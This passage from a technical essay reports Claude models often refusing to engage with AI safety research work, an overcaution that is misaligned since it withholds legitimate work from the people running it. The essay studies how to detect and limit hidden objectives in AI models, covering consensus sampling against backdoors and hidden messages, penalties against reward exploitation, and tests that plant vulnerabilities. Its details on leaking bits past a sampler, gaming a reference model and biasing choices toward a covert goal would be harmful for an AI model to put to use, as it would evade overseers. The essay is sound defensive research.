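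A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour. The silences were no rarer in longer conversations with the same budget. Developers should therefore track the total divergence, since the average per token can look small even after the agent has switched behaviour.

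The theory describes a predictor that nobody can build, and the experiment confirms only part of it. The agent steered its reference toward a simple behaviour for a small penalty, but that behaviour wasn't catastrophic, and Cohen and colleagues say they haven't shown in practice that near-optimal strategies tend to be simple.

Greenblatt's scheme would deal with this case. A person asked to continue a conversation after three silent turns would probably have the teacher speak, and an imitator trained on that continuation would put a high penalty on further silence. The scheme would do less against events that no human continuation has covered, which are the events the theorem is about.

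Replacing KL with another measure of distance from the reference doesn't easily solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities, does worse even with a perfect reference, because only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely. The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* reports that a different penalty for leaving the reference beat the usual KL penalty in experiments. Those experiments were about wrong rewards, but exploitable search can happen even when the reward is right.

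Cohen and colleagues would change the imitator instead. The new imitator keeps every theory of the person that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of those theories. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks a human for help. If the person would choose A 60% of the time and B 40% under one theory, and each 50% of the time under another, the imitator chooses A 50% of the time, chooses B 40%, and asks for help 10%. If deleting the backups has zero probability under any plausible theory, the imitator gives it zero probability too. As long as the true theory is among those the imitator keeps, a model within a KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the actual person.

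The requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a modern system. Cohen and colleagues also accept that the method would limit superhuman performance, which is the same objection Pfau raised.

### Consensus sampling

Taking the lowest of several probabilities also works without a human reference. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) apply a similar rule to a group of AI models, some of which are safe, although the developer doesn't know which. There are *k* models, the developer assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, and R is a whole number that limits the attempts. (This R is not the visible reward.)

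1. The algorithm picks one of the *k* models at random, and that model writes an answer.
2. Each model computes the probability that it would have given this answer.
3. The algorithm accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains and gives no answer.

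Suppose *k* is 3, *s* is 2, and the third model always writes one particular program with a backdoor, which the other two would each write once in a trillion times. The average of the two smallest probabilities is one in a trillion and the average of all three is about a third, so the algorithm accepts the program about 3 times in a trillion. It always accepts an answer to which all three models give the same probability.

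For any set U of unsafe answers, Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an answer from U is at most

$$R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U),$$

where $p_{(1)}(U),\dots,p_{(s)}(U)$ are the risks of the *s* safest models. If the safe models produce a backdoor once in a billion times and R is 10, the group does so at most once in 100 million, whatever the others do. As with quantilizers, nobody has to describe U. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) said that the guarantee means little for harms that today's models produce fairly often. Ten times a 5% chance of a jailbreak is no protection. He sees its use in things a well-aligned model would almost never do, such as planting a backdoor or hiding a message.

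The algorithm also limits hidden messages. It behaves as if the safe models wrote R answers and the other models could influence only which of these it returns, or whether it returns none. An answer can therefore leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits. With R = 4 that is about 2.3 bits, which is a strict limit for a long program, though one bit is sometimes enough to do harm. The limit also applies to each request separately, so a thousand requests could leak about 2,300 bits.

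The guarantee doesn't fit the laboratory's problem so well. Suppose two models choose evenly among the four proposals, and a third chooses evenly among A, B and C. The average of the two smallest probabilities is 0.25 for each of A, B and C, but 0.125 for D, because the third model never chooses it. The group then chooses D in one answer out of seven, or about 7 times a year. Picking one of the three models at random each week would have led to D between 8 and 9 times. A bad model can partly veto D because consensus sampling limits how often bad things happen without setting a minimum for how often good things do.

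Kalai and colleagues mention a variant with the same bounds that would help here. It uses only the *s*-th smallest probability, which is the median when there are three models and *s* = 2. The median for D is 0.25, the same as for the others, so D's probability returns to a quarter. The variant abstains more often, and it can't help if two of the three models avoid D.

### Agreement without shared flaws

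How often the algorithm abstains depends on the *overlap* between the models, which is the sum, over all answers, of the smallest probability that any of the models gives to that answer. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models with no answers in common have an overlap of 0. If two safe models out of three overlap by at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ attempts is at most $0.9^R$, or about 12% for 20 attempts.

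On long texts, the overlap can shrink to almost nothing. Suppose two safe models differ only in style. In each of 1,000 places, one chooses the first of two wordings 60% of the time, and the other chooses the second 60% of the time. Their overlap is less than 2 in a billion, so the algorithm would almost always abstain unless the third model happened to resemble one of them. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. Real models may overlap somewhat more, because a good model tends to continue whatever convention the text has already set. The overlap is much larger for short, tightly specified answers, so the laboratory could apply the algorithm to a form that names only the experiment.

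Overlap doesn't help if the models share a flaw. When every model produces unsafe answers to a request, so does the group. Planting a backdoor may be hard, because an attacker has to get it into more than *k* − *s* of the models, but some jailbreaks already work on many models at once. Three models trained on the same scientific papers might all undervalue D. Developers could reduce shared flaws by training the models independently, on different data and with different methods. But that would also tend to reduce the overlap, which the algorithm needs too.

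The paper's test on images avoids this conflict. Two of its three sources were ordinary samples from one model, Janus-Pro-7B, and the third used the same model to hide a 20-digit credit card number in the picture. The altered images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. Picking a source at random would return an altered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials, and it abstained in 37% of them with R = 1 and in none with R = 4. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The two safe sources had the same distribution, so they overlapped perfectly. The third gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it about as easy to spot as possible. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a check that the algorithm works as predicted, not as a test against a clever attacker.

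To increase overlap on harder tasks, they suggest steering all the models toward one *canonical distribution*, perhaps that of a small model too weak to hide messages or backdoors. The large models could give the small one short hints, or decide at the end whether its answer is valid. The developer would again have a trusted reference, and the large models would supply the ability the small one lacks. For the laboratory, though, a hint as short as "use new samples" would be enough to keep the small model away from D.

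## What experiments show and what a test would need

Nobody seems to have tested the randomization game on a real model. Pfau and Irving reported no experiment in 2025. They said they would soon publish a possible evaluation protocol with datasets, but the protocol and datasets don't appear to have been published. The closest work from UK AISI is *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether four frontier models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants in an AI lab. It confirmed no sabotage, although two of the models, both versions of Claude, often refused to engage with the work. A model's preference among sound answers isn't as easy to see as a refusal.

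The indirect evidence concerns a simpler question, which is whether language models can choose at random when a game rewards it.

### Matching pennies with six models

In matching pennies, two players each pick one of two options. One player, Row, wants the picks to match, and the other, Column, wants them to differ. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a version in which one match pays Row extra. In the most lopsided case, the prizes in dollars, Row's first, are:

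| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

At equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in eight. Each player's probabilities depend on the *other* player's prizes, so raising Row's top prize changes Column's probabilities and leaves Row's at one half. If Row always plays Top anyway, Column can always play Right and earn 20 dollars a round, a third more than the 15 it would earn at equilibrium.

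Foster tested three open-weight models and three commercial ones. Each decision took place in a new conversation, and the prompt described the prizes without asking for randomness. The models reasoned before they answered. In a second condition, they could also call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. They decided whether to call it and how to use the number.

To measure how much an opponent could gain, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half. He chose the opponent's best option using one half and scored it on the other. Scoring it on the same half would have overstated the gain, because the option would partly fit random noise in the sample. The table gives the gain as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, with 95% confidence intervals.

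| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |

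Nemotron's figure is high largely because, as Column, it picked whichever option was listed first in the prompt about 95% of the time. When Left was listed first and the top prize was at its highest, an opponent who played Top would have earned roughly four times the equilibrium payoff.

With the tool, the intervals for Haiku and Luna include zero, but either model could still have been exploitable. Foster's upper limits for an opponent who knew each prompt's exact odds are 14% for Haiku and 19% for Luna. These analyses are exploratory because he chose them after reading the replies.

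The models usually got the theory right. In all 16 of the Gemma replies that Foster read closely, the model worked out the equilibrium odds and then argued for a single option. In one, it wrote that it would be flipping a coin at equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Gemma called the tool in 98% of decisions when the top prize was low, but in only 7% when it was higher. Nemotron called it in 94% of decisions with a higher prize but used the wrong odds, playing Left 31% of the time where the equilibrium was 12.5%.

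An overall count would have hidden some of this. With the lowest top prize and no tool, Gemma as Row took the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed Top first in half the prompts and Bottom first in the other half, so Gemma chose Top in exactly 50% of its replies.

Buhl and colleagues worried that copies of a model might arrive at the same plan without communicating, and copies did tend to agree in this game. Without the tool, two copies playing Row with the same prompt made the same choice well over 80% of the time, except for Gemini at one prize level. Fair random choices would match half the time.

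### Following odds that someone else sets

Foster separately asked the models to choose between two letters, picking one of them with a stated probability. When that probability was 1/4, four of the six models never picked that letter without the tool, and the other two picked it less than 2% of the time.

Suppose the laboratory told such a model to name D with probability 1/4 each week. The model might go a whole year without naming D, as the misaligned one does, so the laboratory couldn't conclude from the record that the model had a hidden objective.

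Foster also showed the models their earlier choices, which made their later choices regular instead of random. When the named letter had a probability of 1/3, Gemma picked it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 ten-decision sequences, while independent draws would produce that count in about 12. Anyone who can see the running count can often predict the last few choices.

With the tool, all six models matched the stated odds about as closely as fair draws would. But they still decided which letter each number selected. At even odds, a model can pick the named letter when the number is below 0.5 or when it is at least 0.5, and either rule is fair. Gemma's choices followed the second rule in 201 of 480 such decisions. Its totals were close to even, so there is no sign of misuse. But a model that sees the number before settling on a rule can pick either letter and choose the rule that justifies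 it.

The prompt also allowed up to four draws. At even odds, a model that kept drawing until it got its preferred letter could succeed 15 times in 16, although the models almost never asked for a second number. A developer could close both gaps by making the model state its rule first and then giving it only one number.

### What post-training does to randomness

*Post-training* teaches a base model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama-3.1 base models of two sizes with four post-trained versions of each.

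They asked every model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 replies from each. The base models' numbers were fairly evenly spread, with a slight lean toward 7. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own version, Llama-Instruct, gave it most of the time, so post-training seems to have magnified an existing bias. The larger models did worse on this test than the smaller ones.

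The models also played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read their probabilities for the next move and countered the most likely one. A perfectly random player would break even. Out of every 100 rounds, the larger base model lost 15 more than it won, and the larger Llama-Instruct lost 50 more. In a hiding game where a random player would escape about 86% of the time, the base model escaped 76% of the time and Llama-Instruct 31%.

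The version trained only to imitate example answers ranked second, behind the base model, in three of the four comparisons. This fits Sinha and colleagues' account, in which reward training strengthens small accidental preferences, but the post-training recipes differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. Llama-3.1 dates from 2024, but Foster's results suggest newer models still have the problem.

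The two studies show that a developer can't assume a model will randomize just because the situation calls for it, or even because the prompt tells it to. But neither study involves a model with a hidden objective or trains a model on a game. Alice, by contrast, would play many rounds against Bob and might learn to randomize, or at least to use a random number properly.

### Planting a weakness and training it away

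Pfau has described a test that would make him fairly confident the game was useful. The tester trains a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then trains it on the game. The game passes the test if the rate of vulnerable code returns to its original level in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of examples the model imitated.

Suppose a model writes vulnerable code on 30% of tasks, training on 5,000 bad examples raises this to 80%, and 2,000 steps of the game bring it back to 30%. If the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the number of bad examples, undoing the effect of 10,000 examples should take about 4,000 steps. The growth rate matters because a tendency from a model's original training could come from far more data. For a million examples, the game would need 400,000 steps if growth is proportional, but 80 million if the steps grow with the square of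 the number of examples.

The vulnerable programs would have to pass the visible check as easily as sound ones do. Otherwise ordinary reward training could remove the model's habit of writing them, and the tester would wrongly credit the game. The tester therefore needs a second copy of the altered model, trained for just as long on the visible reward alone. Pfau and Irving also want a comparison with entropy penalties, and UK AISI suggests trying GFlowNets, KL penalties and games that reward diversity.

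Testing Greenblatt's objection would require another comparison, in which an *unaltered* model plays the game. If its vulnerability rate rises from 30% toward 50%, the game has worsened a model that started out better.

Passing the test wouldn't make the code safe. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the original level may itself be poor. The rate also doesn't measure whether the flaws work together. A model might have 100 flaws per 1,000 programs both before and after, but with the flaws spread over ten kinds at first and 80 of them of one kind at the end. The rate would be back to normal, but the flaws would be much more useful to an attacker.

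A planted habit may also be easier to remove than a real objective. In the password experiments, a few demonstrations undid most of the deliberate failures. UK AISI asks for deliberately misaligned models that take more training to correct and that simple probes of their internal activity can't detect. One of its ideas is a model that misbehaves only after a set number of steps or amount of reward. It also notes that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, has sometimes made planted backdoors worse. The tester would therefore also have to measure the vulnerability rate on tasks unlike those in the game.

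### Attackers, defenders and inspectors

UK AISI's call for a red-team and blue-team protocol doesn't specify the rules. In one natural version, the red team picks a hidden objective and trains a model to pursue it. The blue team receives the model and the visible reward, applies its method, and returns the model. The red team then measures how much the model's answers still serve the objective. The blue team mustn't know the objective. If it did, it could penalize the model directly for pursuing it, which a developer who doesn't know the objective can't do.

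UK AISI also raises the idea of an automated loop in which the blue side trains a model so that even the most successful inspector does badly, while a red agent keeps repairing the inspector. If the inspector's job is to predict the model's choices, this is close to Eysenbach and Levine's game. But a model can defeat an inspector by encrypting the pattern in its choices, so the loop could reward concealment.

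A simple benchmark, which UK AISI also wants, would need tasks whose acceptable answers the testers can list, like the problems in HypoSpace. They could then calculate how often a fair chooser would serve the planted objective. Suppose each task has four acceptable answers and the objective is to avoid one of them. Over 200 tasks, a fair chooser would give that answer about 50 times, with a standard deviation of about 6. A model that gave it only 20 times would stand out, even though it hadn't avoided the answer completely.

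### Looking for an objective nobody has named

In these tests, someone planted the objective and knows what to count. With a model in ordinary use, a tester can at best draw up a list of candidates and check the model's record against each. Suppose the record has *n* two-way choices, and each candidate specifies which option serves it in each place. If the choices are fair and independent, the chance that the share serving at least one of M candidates reaches 1/2 + *t* is at most

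$$M\,e^{-2nt^2}.$$

This is the earlier single-objective bound multiplied by M, and it holds even if the candidates overlap. For 1,000 choices and a 60% tilt, the single-objective bound was about 2 in a billion, so with a million candidates the chance is at most about 0.2%.

Adding candidates costs surprisingly little. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1%, the tester needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(100M)}{2t^2}$$

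choices. For a 60% tilt, that is about 920 choices with a million candidates and about 1,610 with a trillion. Looking for a smaller tilt costs more. A 55% tilt needs about 3,700 choices even with a million candidates.

The laboratory makes only 52 choices a year. A fair chooser would have a 1 in 3 million chance of avoiding D all year, so a year without D is strong evidence if the laboratory already suspects D. But if it checks a million candidates, each of which singles out one of the four proposals every week, the chance that a fair chooser avoids at least one of them all year could be as high as 32%. A second year of data would lower that bound to about 1 in 10 million.

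The tester has to fix the list of candidates before looking at the record, because 1,000 two-way choices allow $2^{1000}$ possible candidates, and one of them matches everything the model did.

The list also has to contain the right objective, or something close to it, and no amount of data makes up for leaving it out. A tester can build candidates from features without knowing which features matter. With 20 yes-or-no features, each of which an objective can favour, avoid or ignore, there are about 3.5 billion candidates, and roughly 1,330 choices are enough to check them all for a 60% tilt. The laboratory could catch the model avoiding D if one of the features is whether an experiment uses old samples, but probably not if the features cover only cost, duration and method. As with Bob's prompts, the search misses anything the available descriptions don't identify.

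A match wouldn't prove that the model has a hidden objective either. The calculation compares the model with a fair chooser, which Foster's models weren't. A model that always takes the first option will appear to favor any candidate objective whose preferred options tend to come first. Shuffling the options removes this effect, but a bias toward certain words or numbers would need its own correction. In an experiment, the tester can compare the altered model with the same model before anyone planted the objective. A developer who suspects a model in ordinary use may not have that earlier version.
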